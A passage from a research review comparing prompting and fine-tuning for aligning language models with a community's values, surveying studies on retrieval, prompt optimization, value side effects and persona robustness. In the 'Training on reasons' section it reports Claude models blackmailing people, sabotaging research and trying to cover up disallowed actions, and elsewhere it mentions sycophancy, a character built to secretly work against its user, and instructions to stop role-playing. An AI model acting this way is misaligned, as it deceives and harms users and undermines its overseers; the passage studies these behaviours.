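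That count leaves out the other 120 questions, which the model already answered correctly every time, so examples could only have made its answers worse. Still, the result is more favourable than SubPOP's, where five retrieved examples often made the predictions worse. Unlike Suh and colleagues, Choenni and Shutova used the same answer format with and without examples.

Retrieval by similarity can pick examples on which the group has no firm view. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SPICA*, tried to avoid this by looking at how members had rated each example. They collected a scenario bank, in which each scenario is a user's question with five kinds of reply: a refusal, a brief factual answer, a detailed one, a survey of several perspectives and a frank opinion. Members of each group rated every reply from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (appropriate). If r(p, y) is member p's rating of reply y,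 the two measures are

stability = −mean over y of [mean over p of (r(p, y) − r̄(y))²]

contrast = mean over p of [mean over y of (r(p, y) − r̄(p))²]

where r̄(y) is the average rating of reply y and r̄(p) is the average rating that member p gives. Stability is high when members agree with each other about each reply. Contrast is high when each member sees a large difference between the replies. A made-up example with three members and two replies shows why both are needed.

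| Scenario | Ratings of a refusal | Ratings of a frank opinion | Stability | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members agree and care | 1, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Members agree but don't care | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Members care but disagree | 1, 3, 5 | 5, 3, 1 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

SPICA ranks stored scenarios by a weighted sum of stability, contrast and similarity to the new question. For each group, a regression sets the weights so that the sum predicts how well a stored scenario's ratings will match those of a new one. SPICA then uses only the top-ranked scenario to show the model a norm.

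Chen and colleagues tested this on four groups of Americans: religious and non-religious Republicans and Democrats. New participants rated GPT-4o's replies to 75 further questions. Compared with GPT-4o without examples, retrieval by similarity alone raised the average rating by 0.019 points on the 5-point scale, and the best version of SPICA raised it by 0.072. The 0.053-point difference between the two methods was not statistically significant across the four groups combined.

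| Group | Similarity alone | SPICA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.13 | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Religious Republicans | −0.07 | +0.09 | +0.16 |
| Non-religious Republicans | −0.11 | +0.05 | +0.16 |

Ordinary retrieval made the replies worse for Republicans, even though it drew on Republicans' own ratings, and SPICA corrected that. This matters more than the small average gain, because the default replies probably fitted Republicans' preferences least. But the evidence is thin, since the improvement for non-religious Republicans only just reached significance (p = 0.044), and one such result among four groups could easily be chance. SPICA's prompt also showed the model a bad reply next to each good one, while the ordinary prompt showed only good ones, so the new measures may not account for all of the improvement.

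The method may have had too little data to work well. Chen and colleagues guaranteed only two ratings per group for each scenario, and two people can agree by chance. A community that collected twenty ratings per group would get a much better estimate of stability. The choice of model mattered too, since the best SPICA prompt raised ratings of Llama-3-8B's replies by only 0.005 points.

### Using a community's own conversations

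Most communities have no scenario bank, but many have an archive of conversations. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tests models on data from 6,919 Reddit communities. For each community, a model read popular posts and comments and wrote a profile of the members' shared values and style of discussion. Seventeen models were then given the profile, a post and an average of four comments, and had to choose the comment that members preferred, as measured by votes.

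The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40.3% of the time and GPT-4o 38.6%, compared with about 25% for guessing. Model size made little difference, as Qwen2.5 improved only from 35.3% with 7 billion parameters to 36.8% with 72 billion. Nobody knows how high a score is possible. Votes depend partly on who comments first, so even a long-standing member would often choose wrongly.

GPT-4o was much better at recognizing a community than at predicting its preferences. Given a post, its comments and how the votes divided, it picked the right community from a list 84% of the time. It did almost as well without the votes, so it was mostly recognizing the subject of the discussion. This is a reason to be cautious about prompts that give only a community's name, since a model can evidently identify what a forum discusses without being able to predict what its members like.

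Models did better with raw conversation in the prompt than with a summary, and worst with only basic facts about the forum. This fits the earlier account of tacit norms, because a summary contains only what the summarizer noticed and can leave out the jokes and tone of the conversation. A group using prompting should therefore probably include some of its actual exchanges, even if it has also written a careful description of itself.

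Accuracy was lower in communities with fewer subscribers. The mixed view predicts this, since pretraining text includes less from small communities. But votes in small communities are also a noisier record of what members like, because two or three people may be enough to put a comment ahead. Lin and Wei's results can't distinguish between these explanations.

They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on community preferences and had it predict individuals' answers to social surveys. The trained model did better than prompts describing the person. In most subject areas it also did better than prompts containing past statements by people with the same demographic traits, though those prompts did better on questions about social inequality. Adding the statements to the trained model's prompts did not reliably improve on either method alone. The comparison favours training, but the information was again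 unequal, because the trained model had learned from thousands of forum discussions that the prompts didn't contain.

### Writing down tacit norms

Another way to improve a prompt is to find a community's unwritten norms and state them. *Decoding the Rule Book* looked for such norms in removed comments from 97 Reddit forums. For each forum, the researchers trained a small classifier that split every comment at random into two pieces, scored each piece separately and added the scores. Because the classifier was trained on fragments, they could then use it to score single phrases and list the ones that most strongly predicted removal.

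| Method | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trained classifier | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Phrase-scoring classifier, whole comments | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Phrase-scoring classifier, three-word phrases only | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| ChatGPT with the forum's name | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT with the forum's rules | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The three-word phrases kept 85% of the phrase-scoring classifier's advantage over chance, measured by AUROC (0.33 of the 0.39 above the chance level of 0.5). They also ranked comments better than ChatGPT did with the official rules. Much of what moderators object to therefore appears in short phrases, which someone could in principle write down.

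The rules did not help ChatGPT on average, perhaps partly because the prompts were worded differently. When the prompt gave the forum's name, ChatGPT had to judge whether the comment would be moderated, but when it gave the rules, ChatGPT had to judge whether the comment was prohibited, which depends on the rules rather than on what moderators do.

Moderators of r/fantasyfootball may follow an unwritten norm that could be stated in a prompt. The trained classifier's F1 on this forum was 0.82, while ChatGPT scored 0.32 when given the forum's name and 0.48 when given its rules. The phrases that predicted removal included "thinking about starting" and "should I use", which people write when they want advice on their own team. The forum has a published rule against separate threads about one's own team. Moderators may have been applying it to comments as well, or the comments may have come from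 threads that broke it. If moderators were stretching the rule, how far they stretch it is unwritten, but one more sentence in the prompt might be enough to explain it.

Turning phrases into such a sentence takes judgement, and the researchers did not put any of the norms they inferred into a prompt. Doing so is the experiment most worth running. If ten sentences about r/fantasyfootball raised ChatGPT's F1 from 0.48 to nearly 0.82, that would undercut one of the best arguments for training, which is that tacit norms can't be put into instructions.

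The phrases can also mislead. In many forums, the word "mod" strongly predicted removal, presumably because people who mention moderators are often complaining about them. The researchers had ChatGPT and Claude generate 50 harmless comments containing the word, and 16 of 60 trained classifiers flagged every one, though the comments' artificial style may have contributed. A careless summary of these results would produce a rule against mentioning moderators. Members could read that rule in a prompt and object to it, but a trained classifier would apply it unseen.

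### Values that prompts hardly move

Even when a community has identified its values and stated them clearly, a model may not act on them. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to answer 500 questions as people who strongly valued, slightly valued, slightly rejected or strongly rejected a given value, and repeated this for 32 values. Another model ranked each answer against texts that expressed the value to a known degree.

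Prompting hardly changed models' support for some values, such as conformity, in either direction. It increased support for hedonism, but decreasing that support was difficult. Models already endorsed security so strongly that most of the change was downward. The models also differed greatly, with Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 changing least, especially when told to reject a kindly value such as benevolence, and Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 changing most. A value's resistance therefore depends on how the developer trained the model and is not a general limit of prompting, so a community may be able to avoid it by choosing another model.

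Combinations of values were harder to control. When a prompt named five values and gave each a different strength, the strongest dominated the answer. On values it was supposed to reject, the model mostly moved towards neutral instead of opposing them. Real communities hold many values at once, and a prompt that lists them all may give the model a caricature of the community based on its most prominent value.

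A more detailed prompt can still help. Kim and colleagues estimated a value profile for each of 22 American groups from 5% of a set of opinion polls, then added the profile to the prompt. The profile raised three models' average accuracy at predicting the group's most common answer by 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points over a prompt that only named the group. Phi-4's accuracy rose from 44.5% to 57.4% on religious groups but fell from 60.3% to 57.2% on regional ones. This pattern makes sense because religion is more closely tied to values than region is, but it also means a community could not count on a gain.

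A system prompt can also rank values, to tell the model which should take priority when two conflict. Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with ConflictScope, a method that generates situations in which two values clash. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) reports that stating a ranking in those tests improved the fit between the models' choices and the ranking by about 23% for a set of three values, but by only about 4% for a set of six. Mahajan and colleagues ran their own test with 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas, and found that adding a ranking to the system prompt rarely helped and often made the fit worse, including for every Claude model they tried.

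This is difficult partly because the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of values. A set of n values has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 for three values, 15 for six and 120 for sixteen. A one-line ranking of sixteen values orders all 120 pairs, but the model has to find the relevant pair in each dilemma. A ranking also doesn't show how much more one value matters than the next. A community that ranks honesty just above kindness would not want a small gain in honesty to justify great cruelty.

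Mahajan and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about communities than it might appear, because the rankings came from the models' own stated preferences. When allowed to call two values equal or say that it depended, the models did so in at least 48% of comparisons, and the researchers ranked the values using only the remaining answers. The prompts therefore often imposed a firm order on a model that had not expressed one. A community with a settled order of priorities might get better results, especially if it gave a few worked cases along with the list.

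### Automatic prompt optimization

People write most prompts by trial and error, while training adjusts millions of numbers automatically. A fairer comparison would also automate the search for a prompt. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does this by improving a prompt in rounds. In each round, the model attempts a few tasks with the current prompt. A language model then reads the attempts and any written feedback, works out what went wrong and proposes a revised prompt. If the revision scores higher on those tasks, it joins a pool of candidates. The method keeps prompts that are best on at least one task, even if their average score is lower, so that it doesn't commit too early to a single approach.

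They compared it with reinforcement learning, which changed the weights of the same model, Qwen3-8B, using the same tasks.

| Task | Original prompt | Reinforcement learning | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Protecting private information (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
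| Average of all six tasks | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

The optimized prompts beat training on five of the six tasks and needed about 3,900 attempts on average, compared with 24,000 for training. This is the best evidence so far that training can have a large advantage over prompting because the prompt was poor. None of the six tasks is about a community's values, though. The closest is a privacy task, in which the model has to get help from an outside model without revealing the user's personal details, but everyone agrees on what counts as success in that task.

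The training method also differed from the one used in most of the community studies. In reinforcement learning, the model receives only a score for each of its own attempts, so it learns slowly. Agrawal and colleagues note that other researchers often use hundreds of thousands of attempts. Most of the community studies used supervised training, in which the model is given the correct answer for each example, and this would be harder for prompting to beat.

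Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, applied prompt optimization to values. They used ten survey questions that place each country on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. A program called MIPROv2 searched for an instruction that would bring a model's answers close to each country's position. The researchers then tested the instruction on countries left out of the search.

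| Model | No country named | "You are a citizen of …" | Optimized instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |
| Average distance | 2.81 | 1.69 | 1.28 |

On average, a handwritten sentence naming the country removed 40% of the distance and the optimized instruction removed 54%, though the handwritten sentence remained better for Llama 3.3. The search's success also depended on which model proposed new instructions. When a 1-billion-parameter model proposed them, the optimized prompts clearly beat the handwritten one only for Llama 4.

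The new countries are a good test of whether an instruction carries over, but the ten questions stayed the same. All five models leaned towards self-expression by default, so an instruction that only pushed their answers to those questions the other way would have helped with most countries. Eren and colleagues note that a smaller distance on this map does not necessarily mean more suitable behaviour in conversation. They also did not train any models, so the table does not show how much of the remaining distance training would remove.

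Prompt optimization worked less well in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), which tried to make models' replies fit their stated values. MIPROv2 searched for a better prompt using 25 examples, but it did not reliably improve the fit and sometimes made it worse. The test used very few examples and compared a model with its own stated values instead of a community's, but the result is a reason not to assume that GEPA's success will carry over to values.

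Prompts with hundreds of worked cases are the other obvious alternative to training, and evidence on them is also scarce. Bigelow and colleagues used up to 128 examples, but their aim was to elicit simple personas. Majumdar and colleagues found that prompting with about 100 past decisions from Bluesky worked roughly as well as prompting with the written policy. Neither study trained the same model on the same cases for comparison.

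Researchers could use Reddit's moderation records to compare fine-tuning and prompt optimization directly. They could take 8,000 decisions from one forum, as Zhan and colleagues did, fine-tune a model on them, and use the same decisions to optimize a prompt for the original model. The prompt could also include as many of the decisions as fit, as examples, and moderators' stated reasons for removing comments could serve as the written feedback that GEPA uses. Fine-tuning improved Mistral's performance by about ten percentage points more than a better cutoff might have, and the comparison would show how many of those points an optimized prompt could recover.

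## Whether trained or prompted values carry over to new situations

In most of the tests so far, a model gave the same kind of answer that its examples or training data contained. A community also needs its values to carry over to new situations. If the college friends train or prompt a model with old exchanges about landlords and failed exams, it should reply as they would when someone has to plan a funeral, without getting worse at everything else. The training view predicts that trained values will carry over better than prompted ones.

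### From questionnaires to dilemmas and games

In *Survey-to-Behavior*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a values questionnaire. The models rated statements covering 20 values, such as achievement and concern for others, from 1 to 6 by how strongly each statement motivated their actions. In each run, the researchers used LoRA to train a model to give low ratings to one value and its usual ratings to the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy to give its usual ratings to every value.

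They then gave the models posts from r/AmItheAsshole. GPT-4o had labelled each post with the value at stake and the verdicts expected from someone who cared a lot or a little about it. In one post, someone just out of debt refuses to lend money to a struggling friend. A model that gives less weight to personal security should be more likely to blame the poster.

| Model | Fall in the target value's rating, new statements | Shift in verdicts, Reddit posts (points) |
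|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 2.24 | 11.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.03 | 2.9 |
| Falcon3 7B | 1.87 | 0.9 |

The actual shifts in verdicts are about half as large as the measure suggests. It adds the drop in the old verdict's probability to the rise in the other verdicts' probability, which counts the same change twice when a verdict should flip. Qwen's 11.4-point shift is therefore really about 6 points.

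All three models changed their questionnaire answers by similar amounts, but only Qwen's verdicts changed much. A community that trained a model on a survey therefore could not tell whether the values had carried over to new situations by asking more survey questions. Evidence from Singapore supports this, since survey training there changed conversational answers only slightly.

Qwen's verdicts moved 34 points for personal security and 33 for concern for others, but 7 points in the wrong direction for conformity in relationships. Nie and colleagues say this happened because the training statements were about politeness, such as smiling at strangers, while the posts were about harder matters, such as setting boundaries. For dependability, the statements and many of the posts were about keeping promises, and all three models moved in the intended direction. But even with similar subject matter,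 Falcon's verdicts for personal security moved 6 points the wrong way, although its rating of that value fell by 2.2 points.

After training the models on whole profiles of values, the researchers also had them play 134 text adventure games. Scores are relative to a player who acts at random, set at 100. When Qwen trained on a profile with little interest in power and more concern for others, its power-seeking fell from 128 to 102 and the harm it did to other characters fell from 194 to 102. Its game score stayed at about 120, so it had not simply begun to play at random. This is a lot of transfer from training on single digits. But the same profile slightly increased Llama's power-seeking, and a profile meant to reduce Llama's moral violations raised them from 88.5 to 91.7. Falcon hardly changed. Nie and colleagues point out that Qwen had behaved worst at the start, so it had the most room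 to improve.

They tested no prompts, so the results show that trained values sometimes carry over, but not that they do so better than prompted ones.

### What else changes when a model takes on a value

Arora, Schluter and colleagues compared the two methods in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026), using eight models and 15 values, including honesty, humour and privacy. They either prompted a model to express a value or trained it with DPO on pairs of answers in which only the preferred answer expressed that value. The models then wrote 6,360 pieces on political issues, and another model listed the values expressed in each piece. The table shows the average share of pieces that expressed the intended value.

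| | Neither | Prompt | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three base models | 1.6% | 1.6% | 8.2% | 24.1% |
| Five post-trained models | 2.8% | 34.4% | 4.2% | 39.2% |

In the post-trained models, the kind most communities use, the prompt produced nearly all of the effect. In the base models, the prompt had no effect before training but tripled the rate afterward. As in SubPOP, training seems to have made the prompt more effective.

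The comparison is somewhat unfair to training. Arora and colleagues trained only a very small, rank-4 LoRA adapter, and had fewer than 3,000 pairs for some values. The measure also favors prompting, because a model told to express honesty can write an essay praising honesty without being any more honest.

The researchers measured side effects in models that had both the training and the prompt. Some were predictable, such as models given justice also expressing fairness. When the researchers tried to instil deception, the post-trained models most often expressed transparency and accountability instead. All 15 values made models more validating and empathetic in tone, which the researchers regard as a step towards sycophancy. Models given humour were also more likely to claim to have a body. Honesty and empathy made models refuse harmful requests more often, but creativity reduced refusals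 even more than deception or violence did, which a writers' group that valued creativity would have little reason to expect. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

The prompt produced most of the value in the post-trained models and may also have caused many of the side effects, so it would be wrong to attribute all of them to training. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports that prompts meant to shape a model's personality can affect its sycophancy and lower its general-knowledge scores, even without training.

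### The value alignment tax

Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, measured side effects of prompting and training on one scale. Their models read a scene and a possible action and gave ratings from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these into scores between −1 and 1 for ten broad values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as power and security. If E(v) is the average score for value v, then

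gain(v) = E(v) after the change − E(v) before

The simplest measure of a side effect is the average shift in another value divided by the gain in the target value. If a prompt meant to raise security raised it by 0.20 and lowered stimulation (the love of novelty) by 0.05, the side effect on stimulation would be −0.25.

The tax measures something else, which is how far values move together from scene to scene. For every pair of values u and w, the researchers calculate R(u,w), the rank correlation between the two values' shifts across scenes. Then

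tax = √(Σ R(u,w)²) / √10

where 10 is the number of values. A high tax means that a scene in which one value shifts a lot tends to be one in which others shift too. It does not show that the shifts are harmful, or even that they are large. If a prompt raised all ten values by the same amount in every scene, there would be no correlation to measure.

The reported taxes are between about 0.09 and 0.16. The sum must leave out each value's correlation with itself, which is always 1, because including it would make the tax at least 1. That leaves 90 correlations. If the printed formula is right, a tax of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of only 0.12/3 = 0.04, which means the values barely moved together.

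Chen and Shen compared the methods on one model, Qwen3-4B, and one goal, reducing its support for power. A positive gain in the table means that support fell.

| Method | Gain | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Eight examples in the prompt | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| DPO, at its highest gain | 0.125 | 0.131 |
| DPO, at the end of training | 0.109 | 0.158 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, at its highest gain | 0.029 | 0.112 |
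| Supervised fine-tuning, at the end of training | −0.008 | 0.128 |

The prompt achieved 72% of DPO's highest gain with a lower tax. Supervised fine-tuning hardly worked. Chen and Shen's discussion credits it with the higher gain, but their figures contradict this. The result covers only one small model and one value, so it is weak evidence for a general ranking. Prompts could also backfire. When the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini examples meant to reduce its support for stimulation, its support rose.

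### Personality traits and task performance

Companies often want a model to have a certain personality, and researchers studying this have compared the methods on more traits. In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to raise each of the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism, openness and conscientiousness) in two models. They used in-context examples, LoRA training and, for the smaller model, activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activity while it answers. The table averages their results over the five traits.

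| Model and method | Gain in the trait (0 to 1) | Change in general-knowledge score (points) | Average size of the change in bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, examples | 0.69 | −7 | 2.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, training | 0.74 | −7 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, steering | 0.39 | −26 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, examples | 0.65 | −2 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, training | 0.75 | −1 | 8.9 |

Training and examples lowered general-knowledge scores by about the same amount, which doesn't support Handa and colleagues' conclusion that examples preserve a model's abilities while training weakens some of them. On a test of practical assistant tasks, Gemma lost 6 points from training and gained 8 from examples, but Llama gained 2 from training and lost 2 from examples. The methods differ more clearly on the bias score, which shows whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give it enough information.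 Training changed that score more than examples did in both models, sometimes towards stereotypes and sometimes away from them.

Training's lead in the traits themselves came entirely from agreeableness. Training raised it by 0.97 and 0.95 in the two models, while examples raised it by only 0.50 and 0.32. On the other four traits, examples were slightly ahead, at 0.73 against training's 0.68 in Gemma and 0.73 against 0.70 in Llama. No method raised openness much, because the models were open by default.

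These gains are weak evidence of how the model would do in new situations. The test items came from the same collection as the training examples, and the classifier that scored the answers came from the work that produced the collection, so a trained model could score well by picking up the collection's style.

### Learning the style without the substance

In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B on 1,085 examples of careful behaviour, such as checking one's work and admitting uncertainty. A draft reported that the model had gained 33.9 points on a measure of self-awareness, scored by another model, and 15.3 points on a programming test. Both gains disappeared when Sadasivan rechecked the results before publishing.

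The programming test had cut answers off at 512 tokens. Doubling the limit raised the untrained model's score from 14.6% to 36.0%, while the trained model's fell from 29.9% to 28.0%. The gain in self-awareness came from unequal instructions to the judge, which counted the trained model's hedging as good judgement. With identical instructions, the trained model scored 12.07 out of 25 and the untrained one 12.39.

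In another test, Sadasivan told the models that their first answers were wrong. The trained model had learned to write phrases like "let me reconsider" without reconsidering, and it corrected its answers 7.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% before training.

A Gemma model trained on answers about French cooking also lost knowledge. The share of required facts in its answers fell from 45% to 38%, even though the training answers were correct. Sadasivan's explanation is that the training answers shared a style but varied in content, so training reinforced the style. All the models had under 2.5 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. But training on a forum's comments could easily have the same effect. A model might learn the in-jokes and the tone, score well with a judge that looks for them, and still misjudge which comments the members would want removed.

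In *VISA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to protect a model's knowledge by leaving the model unchanged. That model writes an answer, and a second model rewrites the answer to fit a target profile of values. The researchers trained the second model with a reward that added two scores, one for matching the profile and one for agreeing with the facts in the original answer.

The rewriter scored 0.87 for consistency with the original, against 0.84 for the best prompted model. Training raised its score for matching the target values from 0.67 to 0.71. Prompted Gemini-3-Pro matched the values better, at 0.75 to 0.76, but its consistency fell to 0.49 with one detailed prompt. So a prompt that strongly emphasises values can also make the output less faithful to the original's facts. The comparison favours the rewriter because it was trained on rewards very similar to the test scores. A rewriter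 also changes only what a model writes, so it would not help a forum that wants a model to make different decisions.

### Why training can stay narrow

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) studied why a trained model might fail to apply what it has learned, which none of these comparisons explains. Their paper, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tests facts instead of values. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same made-up information either in context or through fine-tuning. The facts were fictional or used nonsense words, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon", so the model could not already know them.

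In one test, the model learned descriptions of fictional celebrities, always with the name first, and then had to pick the right name for a description. It was almost never right after fine-tuning, but almost always right when the same sentences were in its context. Putting the information in context also worked better than fine-tuning on simple logical deductions and, by a smaller margin, on a large set of connected facts. Neither method helped much with categories about which the model had learned only one fact.

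Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce the sentences it was trained on, but those sentences don't state all their implications. A model with the facts in context can work them out when asked. Suppose a group trains a model on many statements that its members value frankness above tact. The model might repeat these statements perfectly and still not infer that a member who softened some criticism had let the others down.

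Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to improve fine-tuning. They put the training data in a prompt, had a model write rephrasings and inferences, and added these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set worked nearly as well as learning from context, and in many cases better.

Values may carry over differently from made-up facts. A model has already learned a great deal about honesty, and training on a few behaviours can broadly shift a familiar outlook, as training on archaic bird names did. The narrow generalisation that Lampinen and colleagues found is most likely to affect norms peculiar to one community, which the model has to learn from scratch.

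### Training on reasons

The best evidence on how to make trained values carry over comes from Anthropic. Its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged research in fictional scenarios that gave them a reason to. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4.

| Training data | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
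| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the model also explains its values | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations nearly identical to the test's had surprisingly little effect until the reasons for that behaviour were added, which had a large effect. Another dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, worked as well as the largest set of test-like scenarios, with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. The model trained on this advice data also did best on a broader automated audit, while training on scenarios like the test's did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits.

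The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have, and without this rewriting the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. In separate experiments, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that such documents can also determine what a model learns from later examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values after first training on documents that described different values.

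Prompting contributed to this success. Kutasov and colleagues used system prompt instructions to get Claude to write replies that gave reasons, then deleted the instructions before training. Lampinen and colleagues' remedy also uses a prompted model to do the reasoning, then trains on the results. A community could likewise prompt a model to explain why members would approve or disapprove in many different cases, have members check the explanations, and train on them.

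These results may not carry over to a community's values, because refusing to blackmail people is a value that almost everyone shares and that a model already knows well. The trained values also seem partly tied to a named character, since Claude misbehaved more often in scenarios that gave the AI another name. Anthropic does not regard the problem as solved either. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that Claude and other AI systems had shown notable unwanted behaviour, including attempts to cover up disallowed actions, and that Anthropic increasingly needs to study its models' internal activity to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

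### Predicting which other values will change

If side effects are hard to avoid, it would help to know about them in advance. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four base models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured the effect on 66. The test scenarios set two values against each other. If a model's score for a value goes from a to a′, the effect is

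(a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a)/a if it falls

Suppose training on honesty raises a model's privacy score from 0.40 to 0.55. The effect is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25, so the training closed a quarter of the gap between the original score and 1, even though it did not include privacy.

Such effects are easier to predict from the similarity of the model's internal activity when it acts on each value, measured for example through value vectors, than from the similarity of the values' descriptions. Predictions based on internal activity had a correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with only 0.05 for predictions based on descriptions. The highest correlation any such measure of similarity could reach was 0.89, so most of the pattern remains unexplained.

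A community therefore can't tell from reading its list of values what else training on that list will change. To find out, it would have to compare value vectors, which requires access to the model's internal activity, or train the model and test it widely. Liu and colleagues did not test whether prompts cause the same side effects.

### Which method carries over better

Nobody seems to have given one copy of a model a community's material in a prompt, trained another copy on the same material, and tested both in an unfamiliar kind of situation. The evidence is indirect, and it doesn't support the training view's prediction as a general rule.

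For a value that a model already knows and a community can name, a prompt may well be enough. In Arora and colleagues' post-trained models, a prompt brought out the intended value far more often on average than light training did. DPO reduced support for power somewhat more than a prompt did, but with a higher alignment tax. For norms that are new to the model, putting example cases in the prompt should work better than training on the same cases alone, if Lampinen and colleagues' results for facts hold for values. This approach is limited by how many cases fit in the prompt and how well the model uses them.

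The case for training is strongest when a value has to shape everything a model does, including autonomous work that the prompt's writer didn't foresee. Even then, the result depends on the training data. Communities are most likely to have survey answers and moderation logs, which contain verdicts without reasons. In Anthropic's experiments, training on that kind of data carried over least. A forum that may want to train a model later would benefit from starting to record why its moderators remove things.

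## Whether prompted and trained values hold under pressure

A forum that uses a model to moderate comments can expect some users to argue with the model or tell it to forget its instructions. Friendly users can also make a model less faithful to a community's values by talking to it for a long time. The training view predicts that prompted values will weaken sooner than trained ones, while the selection view predicts that both will last equally well if they start equally strong. Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training, writes in lecture slides that prompting a character gets "shockingly far, but not stable". Two detailed comparisons of the methods disagree about whether prompted values are less stable than trained ones.

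### Training a character into small models

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to take on 11 characters. Most are styles of speaking, such as sarcastic, poetic or nonchalant. Three are closer to values: one loves all living beings, one puts humanity's flourishing first, and one secretly works against the user. For each character, the researchers wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as the humorous character's statement that it is comfortable joking about its own imperfections.

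To produce training data, a larger model answered questions with the constitution in its system prompt, and the small model answered the same questions without it. The small model was then trained with DPO to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. Next, it wrote 10,000 pieces about its character, such as a biography or a letter to an earlier version of itself, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Further training on this material was meant to teach it details that the constitution left out. The finished model needs no constitution in its prompt, so the method moves the effect of a prompt into the weights.

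Maiya and colleagues then tested which traits each model preferred to show, instead of asking it to describe itself. A system prompt told the model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which it had chosen. The model then answered an ordinary question, and a judge model decided which trait the answer showed. The researchers used 25,000 of these choices to give about 150 traits Elo ratings, as used in chess. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, so models from three different developers ended up with similar characters.

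In the robustness test, the models answered 500 questions, each with one of eight wordings of an added instruction to stop role-playing and answer naturally. A classifier then predicted which of the 11 characters each answer came from. On average across the three models, it identified trained characters more reliably than those produced by system prompts or activation steering. Prompted models often went back to sounding like ordinary assistants. Steering held up well in two of the models but poorly in Qwen.

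In another test, the original model wrote the first answer in its usual manner, and the trained model had to continue when the user asked for more. The classifier's F1 was 0.86 to 0.95 for fully trained models and 0.66 to 0.84 for models that had skipped the training on their own writing. The training method therefore also affects how well the values hold.

The eight instructions are a harder test for prompted models than for trained ones. An instruction to ignore earlier requests about style cancels a system prompt, but a trained model has no such request to ignore. If training has made it naturally sarcastic, it can follow an instruction to answer naturally by being sarcastic. One of the eight instructions asks for the style of a standard AI assistant, and a model that stays in character in response fails to do what the user asked.

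### A prompt that went deeper than fine-tuning

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with *Personascope*, a set of 30 tests of how fully a model takes on a persona. They tested GPT-4.1, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 with the personas of Stalin, Marie Curie, Darth Vader and Voldemort. They fine-tuned only GPT-4.1, and only on Voldemort and Stalin.

*Personascope* has two main scores, both from 0 to 1. Persona-adoption depth measures identity and is high if the model introduces itself as the persona, doesn't admit to being an AI or playing a part, and keeps this up when pressed. Value drift mostly measures harmful changes in behaviour. It is high if the model refuses fewer harmful requests, gives in over a long conversation or gives worse answers to moral questions. It also counts when the model claims, in character, to know things the persona could not have known.

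| How GPT-4.1 became Voldemort | Persona-adoption depth | Value drift |
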